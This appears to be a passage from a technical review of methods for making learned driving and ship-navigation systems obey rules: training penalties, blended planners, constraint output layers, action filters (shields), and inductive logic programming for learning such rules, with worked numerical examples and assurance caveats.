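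None of these logics is best for every rule. In the image-classification tests in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), fuzzy logics worked better than DL2 on an if-then rule, and DL2 worked slightly better on a rule about groups of classes. Training with any of the logics made the network satisfy the rule much more often but slightly reduced its accuracy. A poorly chosen weight for the rule's term could reverse the ranking of the logics, so a developer has to report the weight along with the logic, and an assurance engineer should ask how sensitive the results are to it.

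### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

Training can make the car stop at red lights or make it fail to recognise them. The outcome depends partly on the slopes of the loss, because training changes an output more when the loss is steeper with respect to it. For the red-light rule, the slope towards stopping is P(red)/S and the slope towards "not red" is (1 − P(stop))/S, where S is the probability that the rule holds.

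| Scene | P(red) | P(stop) | Slope towards stopping | Slope towards "not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably stopping at a red light | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| About to run a red light | 0.9 | 0.05 | 6.21 | 6.55 |
| Driving through a green light | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.05 |

In the first scene, the rule mainly pushes the network towards stopping. When the car is about to run the light, the rule pushes slightly harder towards lowering P(red) than towards stopping. At a green light there is nothing to correct, but the rule still lowers P(red), and most driving scenes contain no red light.

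He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this effect implication bias and demonstrate it on a small artificial dataset. Each colour in the dataset always came with its own shape, such as blue with circles and green with squares. The network was trained on labels for shape only, plus a single rule linking blue and circle. It had classified the colours correctly before this training, but afterwards it no longer classified anything as blue. Most items were neither blue nor circular, and the many small corrections from them added up. In one version of the test, the network also began to misclassify shapes, even though it had labels for them.

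Their remedy gives less weight to items with a low loss, either by ignoring those below a threshold or by squaring the losses. Squaring would multiply each slope in the table by twice the loss, which shrinks the green-light slopes to a fifth and almost quadruples those for the car about to run the light. This greatly reduces the influence of irrelevant scenes, but it doesn't change the relative sizes of the slopes within each scene. Training can therefore still lower the loss for the car about to run the light by moving the network towards predicting that the light is not red.

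A low rule loss may reflect a reasoning shortcut, in which the network satisfies the rule by getting its predicates wrong, for example by lowering P(red) instead of stopping. An engineer can prevent this by computing P(red) with a separate detector that the rule's loss cannot alter, so the network can reduce the loss only by stopping. Labels for traffic lights also help, because the ordinary loss then penalises a wrong P(red).

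### Adding rule scores to learned evidence

Blending leaves the rules out of the network's training. *RuleFuser* takes this approach because training directly on traffic rules would require examples of violations, which driving logs rarely contain. The method combines a learned planner with a rule-based one in four steps.

1. A path generator draws smooth curves from the car's current state to different states it could reach within three seconds. These are the candidate trajectories.
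2. The rule-based planner scores each candidate with its rule hierarchy. An exponential formula converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and the planner multiplies the shares by a fixed budget to get prior counts. A prior count of 80 has the same influence as 80 recorded drivers choosing that candidate in the same scene.
3. A neural network estimates how much evidence its training data contain for each candidate in such a scene. It does so with a normalising flow, a model of how densely the training examples cover each region of an abstract space. The total density is fixed, so placing more evidence on familiar scenes leaves less for unfamiliar ones.
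4. The system adds the two sets of counts and selects the candidate with the largest sum.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B. The rules favour A, with prior counts of 80 for A and 20 for B, while the training data favour B by 19 to 1.

| Scene | Evidence (A, B) | Sum (A, B) | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50, 950 | 130, 970 | 12% |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 19 | 81, 39 | 68% |

Human drivers favour B equally strongly in both scenes. The outcome differs because the familiar scene has 1,000 units of evidence and the unfamiliar one has only 20. With these prior counts, the data outweigh the rules once the total evidence exceeds about 67 units. The developer can change this threshold by adjusting the budget, without retraining the network.

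Even a candidate that breaks the top rule can therefore be chosen if it has enough evidence. The evidence measures how closely a scene and a path resemble the training data, so it is also high for bad habits that are common in those data, such as rolling through stop signs.

The path can also change after the rules have scored it. The network predicts a small correction for each candidate path, and the system adds the matching correction to the path it selects. An assurance engineer would want to check the corrected path against the rules again, because a shift of a few centimetres can take a wheel over a line.

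### Blended planning in Boston and Singapore

The tests of *RuleFuser*, published in 2024, used recorded driving from nuPlan, a public dataset. Each network learned from driving in either Boston or Singapore, then planned driving in both cities. Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore, and the Boston scenes were denser, with an average of 11.3 neighbouring vehicles compared with 3.2 in Singapore.

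The safety score depends only on whether a plan collides or leaves the road, and lower is better. A plan scores 0 if it does neither, 33.3 if it only leaves the road, 66.7 if it only collides, and 100 if it does both. The average score therefore equals two-thirds of the collision percentage plus one-third of the off-road percentage.

| Test in the unfamiliar city | Planner | Collisions | Off-road | Safety score | Average distance from the human path |
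|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Boston, tested in Singapore | Learned | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.55 | 0.76 m |
| | Rule-based | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 | 1.08 m |
| | Blended | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.96 m |
| Trained on Singapore, tested in Boston | Learned | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.75 | 0.57 m |
| | Rule-based | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 | 1.04 m |
| | Blended | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.61 | 0.85 m |

Blending improved the learned planner's safety score by 58% in Singapore and 19% in Boston. In Singapore, the rule-based planner alone scored 0.25, so nearly all the gain was available without any learning. The blended planner did only 0.02 better than that, and the published results include no margins of error. The Boston result is stronger evidence for blending, because the two planners scored almost the same separately but did clearly better together.

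The rule-based planner had the highest collision rate in Boston because its collision rule assumes that other vehicles hold their current speed. In one example, it planned to move off too slowly, and the recorded car behind accelerated into it. The test exaggerated the problem somewhat, because the recorded car could not brake, as a real driver probably would have.

Blending improved safety but made the plans less like human driving. In the unfamiliar cities, the blended planner's average distance from the human path was 26% greater than the learned planner's in Singapore and 49% greater in Boston. The increase was larger on familiar roads. When the planners were trained and tested in Boston, the distance rose from 0.41 to 0.70 metres, while the safety score improved only from 0.55 to 0.51. A greater distance isn't necessarily worse driving, since the recorded driver may have broken a rule,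 but an engineer would want to know what the car does differently.

Varying each planner's share of the decision with familiarity gave a better trade-off between safety and imitation than keeping the shares fixed, which supports the use of evidence. The measure of familiarity seems coarse, though. The network trained on Singapore assigned only about a fifth less evidence in Boston than in Singapore, even though traffic drives on the opposite side of the road. The small size of the drop may be partly justified, because following a straight lane is much the same in either city.

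All these tests were open-loop, meaning that the system produced a three-second plan and a program compared it with the recording. The car never drove the plan, so small errors could not build up and other drivers could not react. The collision rates can therefore be used to rank planners, but not as accident rates in a safety case. Applying the 0.34% rate to the 1,200 three-second periods in an hour would give about four collisions an hour, but this calculation is invalid because a real vehicle replaces its plan many times in three seconds.

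Later work has made the open-loop design look weaker. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, point out that a planner can do well in open-loop tests by extrapolating from the car's initial motion, without learning the principles of driving. Researchers have since moved towards closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car follows its own plans. According to *RAD-LAD* (2026), many leading learned planners struggle in these tests to match the reliability of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and planners that only imitate drivers often followed safety constraints poorly. *RAD-LAD* also reports that its own planner, which can replan its route around obstacles, clearly outperforms both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids built on it. These findings support keeping a rule-based component, but they don't show whether giving it more weight in unfamiliar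 situations works in closed-loop driving. *RuleFuser* lists that test as future work.

### Written traffic rules with learned weights

In *RuleFuser*, the developer decides how much influence the rules have. In *SafeAuto*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let a program learn the influence of each rule separately. A language model takes in video and recent control signals, describes what the car should do next, and then predicts speed and steering. A second component compares the proposed action with traffic rules.

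The rules come from the California Driver Handbook. GPT-4o restated each one in a fixed "when … you should …" form and then translated it into logic. For BDD-X, one of the two test datasets, the system uses 35 formulas over 16 possible actions and 20 observed conditions, such as a stop sign. Some formulas express traffic law, while others have the system follow the language model's proposal or continue what the car has been doing.

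A Markov logic network combines the formulas. It gives each one a weight, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the total weight of the formulas that the action satisfies. Suppose the light is red and the language model proposes accelerating. The weights here are invented:

| Formula | Weight | Accelerate | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light: do not accelerate | 4 | Broken | Satisfied |
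| Model proposes accelerating: accelerate | 2 | Satisfied | Broken |
| Car has been accelerating: keep speed or accelerate | 3 | Satisfied | Broken |
| Total | | 5 | 4 |

If these are the only two actions, stopping has a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁵), or 27%. The red-light rule has the highest weight, but the other action is more likely because the other two weights add up to more. A strict rule hierarchy would prevent this. Without the third formula, stopping would have a probability of 88%.

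Training sets the weights so that the network reproduces the correct actions in recorded driving and in simulated combinations of conditions, including rare and dangerous ones. The rules are hand-written, or at least translated from written law, while how much each one counts is learned from the data. When the most probable action contradicts the language model's proposal, the system prompts the model again with what the car should do. The system resembles an action filter, except that the language model still writes the final answer.

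Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by adding components one at a time. The second dataset, DriveLM, contains simpler scenes.

| Version | Violations, BDD-X | Violations, DriveLM | Correct actions, BDD-X | Correct actions, DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 11.64% | 1.03% | 61.75% | 60.58% |
| + loss suited to numbers | 8.44% | 1.46% | 61.94% | 63.21% |
| + retrieval of similar scenes | 5.90% | 1.03% | 91.00% | 74.01% |
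| + Markov logic network | 4.50% | 0.75% | 92.18% | 74.60% |

The weighted rules removed about a quarter of the remaining violations on each dataset. That was about 30 violations in the 2,123 test conversations of BDD-X and about two in the 685 of DriveLM. The DriveLM difference is too small to support any conclusion.

Retrieving similar scenes improved accuracy far more than the rules did, but that gain also depended on the predicates, which are observed conditions such as "stop sign present". When the system searched for similar scenes without using predicates, accuracy on BDD-X was 59.91% instead of 91.00%. A small set of predicates can also make the rule component harmful. With only the five most common ones, the full system got 87.75% of actions right, less than it did without any rules. Zhang and colleagues say that better predicate extraction is a priority for future work.

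The formulas need checking before anyone relies on the violation rates. The BDD-X formula for a red light forbids accelerating, overtaking on the left and yielding. It does not require the car to stop, so a car that crosses the junction at a steady speed satisfies it. The DriveLM version only forbids driving fast. The violation rates appear to count breaches of these formulas. If they do, a car could run red lights and still have a violation rate of zero.

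### Claims a soft rule can support

An assurance engineer can use a soft rule to support a claim about how often the rule is broken. The claim must state the formula, the test conditions and a margin of error. For example, roughly five violations remained in 685 DriveLM conversations. If the conversations are independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is twice the observed rate and higher than the observed rate without the rules.

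With a training penalty, such tests are the only evidence, because the network contains no separate rule to inspect and its final loss measures performance only on the training scenes. Retraining may change how often the network breaks the rule even if the penalty stays the same, so the engineer has to repeat the tests. The safety case should also include the accuracy of each predicate in the rule's condition, measured separately, to show that the network did not improve its compliance by failing to detect red lights.

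Blending and weighted rules give an auditor more to examine, because the rules are still present when the vehicle drives. The system can log the prior counts and the evidence for each decision, so the auditor can find every case in which the data overrode the rules. These logs support a claim such as "the vehicle departed from the rules' first choice in 2% of scenes, and experts reviewed all of them". They also show which rules the vehicle overrides most often.

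The counts can support a guarantee if the developer limits the total evidence. In the example with prior counts of 80 and 20, the rules' choice always wins if the total evidence is below 60. The learned planner then decides only when the rules have a weaker preference. But this gives up much of the benefit of learning, and the guarantee covers only the choice between candidates, not the correction the network adds afterwards.

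Soft rules suit preferences with legitimate exceptions, such as keeping to the middle of a lane, where occasional departures do little harm and strict enforcement could be harmful. They are a poor fit for a rule such as "never enter an occupied runway", because a low average violation rate gives no assurance that the next command will obey the rule.

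## Making every output obey the rules

Enforcing a rule on every output requires a mechanism between the learned model and whatever acts on that output. For a perception network, which labels what appears in camera images, the mechanism can be an output layer that corrects the network's scores to satisfy a set of logical requirements. For a planner, it is usually an action filter.

### Detectors that contradict themselves

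Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how much perception networks need correcting. They used 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which every box around a road user or traffic light carries some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "brake" or "left pavement". They wrote 243 requirements by hand. Most forbid two labels from appearing together, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Others link actions to road users. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. About one in 440,000 possible label combinations satisfies all 243.

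Six video detectors that learned only from labels broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. The share varied with the minimum score for a label to count as predicted, and reached 99% when that minimum was 0.9.

Many of these violations were probably omissions. A typical prediction broke about two requirements, and a prediction with no labels breaks exactly two. This is because every box must be labelled as a road user or traffic light, and nearly every box needs a location. But all six detectors reported some lights as both red and green at once, which leaves a planner with no sensible way to respond. Penalising violations during training did not significantly reduce their number.

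The 90% figure describes detectors from 2022, so an engineer should measure the rate again for the detector in use. A successor dataset, *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), adds American roads and has its own requirements. Training with these requirements took about 2.75 times as long as training without them.

### Correcting the scores

Suppose a network gives "red" a score of 0.8 and "green" a score of 0.6 for the same light, and any score above 0.5 switches a label on. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, in *CCN+*, resolve such conflicts with a layer that can enforce any requirements built from "and", "or" and "not". *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes its two phases, compiling the requirements and applying them, which come down to four steps:

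1. The developer puts the labels in order.
2. A program turns each requirement into an if-then rule whose conclusion concerns the last of its labels. With red before green, "not both" becomes "if red, then not green".
3. Starting from the last label, the program looks for rules that could make opposite demands on it, and adds a rule about earlier labels that prevents the clash.
4. At run time, the layer goes through the labels in order and adjusts each score to satisfy its rules.

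Step 3 prevents earlier choices from leaving a later output with no valid value. For example, the rules might be "anything indicating left is a vehicle" and "no pedestrian is a vehicle", with "vehicle" last in the order. If the layer accepted both "pedestrian" and "indicating left" first, no value for "vehicle" would satisfy both rules. Combining the two rules gives "if pedestrian, then not indicating left", which the layer applies before it reaches "vehicle".

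A simple way to enforce "if red, then not green" in step 4 is to cap the green score at 1 minus the red score. Whenever red is above 0.5, the cap is below 0.5, so the two labels can never both be on. Here the cap is 0.2, and the layer reports a red light. If the developer had put green first, the layer would keep green at 0.6, lower red to 0.4 and report a green light, even though the network scored red higher.

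Giunchiglia and colleagues corrected the ROAD-R detectors' outputs differently, using a solver that finds the permitted combination of labels with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing a label is the detector's average precision on that label multiplied by its confidence in the label's current value. If a detector labels a traffic light both red, with confidence 0.8, and green, with confidence 0.6, and its average precision is 0.5 for both colours, the penalty is 0.40 for switching off red and 0.30 for switching off green, so the solver switches off green. If the average precision for red is only 0.3, the penalty for switching off red falls to 0.24, so the solver switches off red and the light is labelled green.

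| Correction | Red | Green | Reported light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | Red and green |
| In order, red first | 0.8 | 0.2 | Red |
| In order, green first | 0.4 | 0.6 | Green |
| Cheapest change, equal precision | 0.8 | 0.499 | Red |
| Cheapest change, low precision for red | 0.499 | 0.6 | Green |

All four corrections satisfy the requirement, but two of them allow the planner to drive on. The layer guarantees only that the labels are consistent, so the engineer still has to choose the order or the penalties so that mistakes fall on the safe side, for instance by always putting red first.

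A semantic probabilistic layer does not need an order. It combines the network's probabilities with the rules so that forbidden combinations get a probability of zero, as *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) explains. If the two scores are independent probabilities, "both" has a probability of 0.48, "red only" 0.32, "green only" 0.12 and "neither" 0.08. Removing "both" and rescaling the rest to add up to one gives "red only" 0.62, "green only" 0.23 and "neither" 0.15. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends the method to requirements that also involve continuous quantities. A rule about distance or speed would need this extension.

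These exact methods become slow on large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) speeds up the correction by treating a choice such as the colour of a light as one variable with several values. For example, the network might give red 0.3, green 0.5 and amber 0.2 when the labels already settled mean that the light must be red. The layer then makes red the most probable colour while keeping the probabilities close to the originals, by averaging red and green and separating them by a small margin. With a margin of 0.01, red becomes 0.405, green 0.395 and amber stays at 0.2. If the rules permit several values, the layer picks the one the network rated highest.

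In a test of finding paths across game maps of 30 by 30 squares, the exact methods ran out of time and approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, while CASPER's paths were always valid. The other tests used Sudoku puzzles and sums of handwritten digits, so they provide little evidence of how the layer would perform on a road.

Correcting labels does not have to make a detector less accurate. On ROAD-R, changing as few labels as possible lowered the accuracy of all six detectors, but weighting the changes and minimising their total weight did not lower it for any of them. The detector that was most accurate before correction stayed at 30.78 with weighted correction alone. It rose to 31.78 when training penalised violations and to 31.81 with both, so nearly all the improvement came from training. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise from 28.8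 to 30.3 on the same dataset when the correcting layer was in place during training.

### Checking a ship's actions before it takes them

An action filter applies the same principle to behaviour. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that maps each state to the set of actions allowed in it. If the agent chooses an action outside that set, it must take one from the set instead.

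*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) describes a filter of this sort for a simulated container ship, based on the pair's earlier formalisation of the collision regulations. They kept the rules on crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters and the duty of a stand-on vessel to hold its course. They also added a formula for the last-minute manoeuvre, which the earlier work had left out. It requires the ship, whenever there is an emergency, to carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is over. This rule ranks highest, followed by the three duties to give way, which share a rank, and then the duty to hold course.

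A statechart, a diagram of situations and the conditions for moving between them, keeps track of which rule applies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that it follows the ranked rules. At each decision, the current situation determines what the ship may do:

- If no encounter rule applies, the agent may choose any ordinary combination of acceleration and turning rate.
- If the ship is the stand-on vessel, it may only keep its course and speed.
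- If the ship has to give way, it may only start a turn that the filter has verified.
- In an emergency, a separate controller steers.

The filter first discards actions that turn the ship the wrong way or by less than 20 degrees in 40 seconds. A turning rate of 0.012 radians per second is enough, since it changes the heading by 27.5 degrees. The filter then simulates each remaining turn and predicts where both ships will be, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed. It enlarges the other ship's outline by a safety margin. A turn passes if the outlines never overlap and the ships are no longer on a collision course at the end. If no turn passes, the filter extends the manoeuvres by another 40 seconds, either turning further or straightening out, and tries again, up to a limit of 200 seconds. The agent then chooses among the turns that passed.

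The emergency check makes a weaker assumption about the other ship. It computes every position that ship could reach in the next 180 seconds with a speed of at most 10 m/s and an acceleration of at most 0.045 m/s². Over that time, even this slight acceleration can put a ship 729 metres from where it would otherwise have been. The filter declares an emergency if holding course would take the container ship through any of those positions at a time when the other ship could be there.

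### Measured violations and collisions

Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters between two ships, using 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. They trained three types of agent, ten of each. The baseline agent lost reward for collisions but not for breaking encounter rules. The rule-reward agent also lost reward according to the distance, direction and speed of the other ship. The third agent had the same reward and trained with the filter on. Krasowski and Althoff also tested the first two types with the filter added after training.

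| Agent | Filter | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run | Emergency steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | Added after training | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward | Added after training | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 9.96% |
| Trained with filter | During training and use | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 6.18% |

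The violation count includes every ten-second step in which a stand-on vessel failed to hold its course, so one long breach can count many times. The violation counts of zero follow from the design, because the filter enforces the same rules that the test checks. The collision counts of zero are observed results from 600 distinct encounters, which rule out collision rates above about 0.5% at 95% confidence, but only for encounters like those in the test.

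The reward for following the rules lowered the collision rate by only about a tenth. That reward came from earlier work on ship navigation and contained no requirement to turn by 20 degrees or to hold course, so this is not quite a comparison of soft and hard versions of the same rule. A reward computed from the formulas might have done better, but the agent could still have disobeyed them.

Krasowski and Althoff also tested the agents on 49 encounters from real traffic off the US coast, replacing one of the recorded vessels with the simulated ship. The unfiltered agents collided in only two of 490 runs (0.41%), so this test gives little evidence of how many collisions the filter prevents. The unfiltered rule-reward agent broke the rules slightly more often than the baseline, 0.82 times per run against 0.75.

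### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof of rule compliance holds under five stated assumptions, and the emergency check needs limits on how the other ship can move. An engineer who cites the proof has to show that each assumption holds where the ship will sail.

| Subject | Assumption | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Open sea without static obstacles or traffic lanes | A shoal on the side to which the ship must turn |
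| Other vessels | One other vessel, and both have engines | A third ship, or a yacht under sail |
| Own dynamics | The ship moves exactly as a simple model predicts | Wind or current slows the turn |
| Sensing | The filter knows the other ship's state without error | A radar track with the wrong heading |
| Start | No encounter rule applies yet | A crew hands over control during an encounter |
| Other ship's limits | At most 10 m/s and 0.045 m/s² | A ferry travelling at 12 m/s |

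Some of these assumptions are easier to relax than others. If the other ship may be faster, the engineer can raise the speed limit in the emergency check, though the filter will then declare more emergencies. Allowing a third ship is harder, because the regulations do not settle conflicts between duties to different ships.

Even if its assumptions hold, the proof does not rule out a collision. The regulations require a vessel to minimise risk in an emergency but don't specify how, so Krasowski and Althoff could not formally verify their emergency controller.

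### What a filter costs, and the remedies

A filter may leave the agent with no permitted action. *ShardNet* (2026), which builds hard limits into a neural controller, therefore requires that every input have at least one safe output. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) guarantees its requirements only where they can all be met at once. Requirements on labels are usually the same for every image, so a developer can check once that they can all be met. ROAD-R's requirements, for example, allow nearly five million combinations of labels. Rules on actions are much harder to check in this way because they depend on where everyone is.

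The usual remedy is a fallback manoeuvre. Planners for cars and aircraft look for one that ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still off the road. For Krasowski and Althoff's ship, the fallback is normally to steer behind the other vessel's stern. The ship turns by 90 degrees instead if the other vessel is coming almost head-on, and speeds up briefly if it is far behind. The fallback has to start early enough to work, and Krasowski and Althoff set the timing by hand. They suggest using a theorem prover to confirm that the chosen parameters always leave a legal way out, but consider such a proof difficult.

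When rules conflict, the filter can relax them by rank. It starts with the highest-ranked rule and adds the others in order, skipping any that would leave no permitted action. The vehicle then breaks a rule only when no available action satisfies both that rule and the higher-ranked rules already in force. This is a weaker claim than full compliance, but an auditor can check it if the filter logs every rule it skips. Someone with authority over the rules must approve the ranking.

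The agent trained with the filter was also slower, averaging 647 seconds per run, 19% longer than the unfiltered rule-reward agent. Guarding against everything another ship could do would slow it further, so Krasowski and Althoff reserve that prediction for emergencies and otherwise expect the other ship to hold its course and speed. Designers of filters for cars face the same choice. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one filter that plans for the worst-case positions of surrounding vehicles and another that uses their probable positions. Using probable positions blocks fewer actions, but makes the guarantee probabilistic. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the developer set this trade-off directly. The software calculates the risk of every action in every state, and a threshold determines which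 actions it blocks.

Computation time depends on how much of the work the developer can do in advance. Finding the lowest-penalty correction to a set of labels is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Yet with 41 labels and 243 requirements, the solver took about a millisecond at most. CCN+ and CASPER compile the requirements beforehand, which leaves the vehicle less to compute while driving. The ship's filter has to search during the voyage, but it considers only a few dozen actions and discards illegal turns immediately. If the agent could choose any acceleration and turning rate, there would be infinitely many actions to check. The filter could then move a proposed action to a nearby permitted one, but it would first have to work out the whole permitted region.

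A learner may also come to depend on the filter. Adding the filter only after training avoids this but can sharply reduce performance. On the generated encounters, the rule-reward agent's success rate in reaching its goal fell from 90.7% to 47.6%, probably because the filter forced it into situations it had rarely seen in training. On the milder recorded encounters, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 82.4%. Training with the filter on largely prevents this loss if the learner gets the right feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of the learner that estimates how good an action is, learn from both the action the vehicle proposed and the one it executed. Otherwise, the critic may rate an unsafe proposal highly because the action that replaced it had a good result.

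An agent trained this way may never learn to avoid danger on its own. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a benefit, since the agent can concentrate on its task. In a safety case, however, relying on the filter makes it a single point of failure. Krasowski and Althoff did not test their filtered agent with the filter switched off, so we don't know how safely it would steer alone. They deducted a small amount of reward each time the emergency controller took over, which gives the agent a reason to avoid situations that trigger it. An engineer can also run the agent without its filter in simulation, track how often the filter intervenes in service, and require the vehicle to stop or hand over control if the filter fails.

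### A filter does not depend on who wrote its rules

PiShield, the software of Stoian and colleagues, needs only the number of scores and the location of a requirements file to build an output layer. Each line of the file holds one requirement, with no record of whether a person or a program wrote it. Action filters also work the same way whether a person or a program wrote their rules. The runway clause becomes a filter rule if the filter blocks every taxi command that would make `cross_runway(V0,V2)` true while `landing_runway(V1,V2)` is true.

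An induced rule can therefore be enforced as strictly as a written one, even where it is wrong. A filter with the induced runway rules would have let through the five incursions that those rules missed. A filter using the driving rule that permits speeding while overtaking would allow it every time. The rest of the planner might compensate for such an error in a soft rule, but a hard rule that wrongly forbids the only safe action always blocks it. The engineer should therefore review a rule more strictly before putting it in a filter than before adding it to a training penalty.

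Hand-written rules can pick up errors from data as well. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only the requirements that every label in ROAD-R satisfied. Because some labels were wrong, they left out the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, so their output layers allow that contradiction.

The guarantee also does not cover whether the network assigns the predicates correctly. A network that consistently swaps red and green still satisfies the requirement that a light has exactly one colour, so an output layer that enforces this requirement would change nothing. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes that many neuro-symbolic methods assume that constraints are enough to give a network's internal symbols their intended meaning. It uses a constraint solver to check whether the rules allow only one meaning for each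 symbol. The one-colour rule alone allows more than one, because the colours are interchangeable. An action filter that receives the swapped colours would stop the car at green lights, let it drive through red ones, and log no violations.

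## Inducing a rule from a handful of examples

The rule that a program induces for a filter depends on what people give the program. Marine Rule 13, on overtaking, is a good case to follow because its legal wording is short and contains an exact angle, so anyone can compare the learned version with the law.

### The learning task

Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, give the standard definition of an ILP task. The inputs are background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺, negative examples E⁻ and a hypothesis space, which contains every set of clauses that the learner may consider. The learner has to find a hypothesis H in that space that meets two conditions:

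```
B ∪ H ⊨ e    for every e in E⁺     (completeness)
B ∪ H ⊭ e    for every e in E⁻     (consistency)
```

The sign ⊨ means "entails". If everything on its left is true, the example on its right must be true too. The runway clause, for example, entails `collision(a2, a1)` once B records that a1 is landing on the runway that a2 is crossing. A negative example is `collision(a4, a3)`, in which a4 crosses runway r3 while a3 lands on r2. A clause that did not require both aircraft to use the same runway would entail this example too, so it would be complete but not consistent.

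Usually many hypotheses meet both conditions, including a useless one that just lists the positive examples. Most learners therefore prefer short hypotheses, and differ mainly in how they search for them.

### Generalising from a bottom clause

Progol, which Stephen Muggleton introduced in 1995, starts from a single example. It builds a bottom clause, the most specific clause that entails the example given B, and then generalises from it:

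1. The program picks a positive example.
2. It collects every fact about the objects in the example that follows from B.
3. It replaces the objects' names with variables. The result is the bottom clause.
4. It drops conditions from the bottom clause, which produces shorter clauses that cover more cases.
5. It scores these clauses on all the examples and keeps the best.
6. It sets aside the positive examples that this clause covers and starts again with one that remains.

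PyGol, the system in the marine study, builds a bottom clause for every example and then compares the clauses it can derive from them.

The bottom clause keeps the search small by excluding any condition that is false of the example. But *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) recounts a proof that this method, called inverse entailment, is incomplete, so it can miss some correct hypotheses. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) adds that systems that learn one clause at a time in this way tend to return overly specific rules.

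### Ruling out hypotheses that fail

Cropper and Morel designed Popper to search whole hypotheses instead. Popper generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples and, if it fails, rules out others that must fail for the same reason. This works because adding a condition to a clause can only make it cover fewer cases, and adding a clause to a hypothesis can only make it cover more. So if a hypothesis misses a positive example, Popper can rule out every more specific version, and if it covers a negative example, every more general version.

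Their small demonstration has eight hypotheses about how to find the last letter of a word. The positive examples pair "laura" with "a" and "penelope" with "e". The negative examples pair "emma" with "m" and "james" with "e".

| Hypothesis | Test result | Hypotheses ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first letter | Misses both positive examples | Two that add conditions to it |
| Take the second letter | Covers both positive examples, but also "emma" with m | Two that add another clause to it |
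| Reverse the word and take the first letter | Correct on all four | Search ends |

Popper needs only three tests. The second row shows that one negative example can change the learned rule. Without "emma", the program would have returned "take the second letter", which is right for both positive examples by coincidence.

Later versions of Popper add a stage, described in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025). They save any hypothesis that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, then look for the smallest combination that covers all the positive examples. This helps when a hazard arises in several ways that need separate clauses.

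### What people still write by hand

Popper needs a file that defines its hypothesis space. For the runway clause, the file could look like this:

```
head_pred(collision,2).
body_pred(landing_runway,2).
body_pred(cross_runway,2).
type(collision,(aircraft,aircraft)).
type(landing_runway,(aircraft,runway)).
type(cross_runway,(aircraft,runway)).
max_vars(3).
max_body(2).
max_clauses(1).
```

The first three lines name the predicates that may appear in the head and the body, and give the number of arguments each takes. The types prevent the program from trying clauses in which an aircraft lands on another aircraft. The last three lines limit the number of variables, conditions and clauses. The runway clause uses three variables, so Popper could not have found it if the engineer had set `max_vars` to 2, however many examples it had.

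Treloar and his co-workers chose PyGol for the marine study partly because it infers such restrictions from the background knowledge. That saves writing the file, but people still have to write the background knowledge and turn sensor readings into predicates. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which applies Popper to robot demonstrations, needs a grounding mechanism for that last step. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) proposes that a language model choose the predicates and restrictions. An assurance engineer would then have to review those choices as well as the rule.

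### Learning the overtaking rule from five examples

Rule 13 of the collision regulations counts a vessel as overtaking when it comes up with another from "more than 22.5° abaft her beam". The beam is the direction at right angles to the hull, so the overtaking arc runs from 112.5 to 247.5 degrees, measured clockwise from the bow of the ship ahead. A vessel in any doubt must assume that it is overtaking. An overtaking vessel does not become a crossing one if the bearing later changes, and it must keep clear until it is "finally past and clear".

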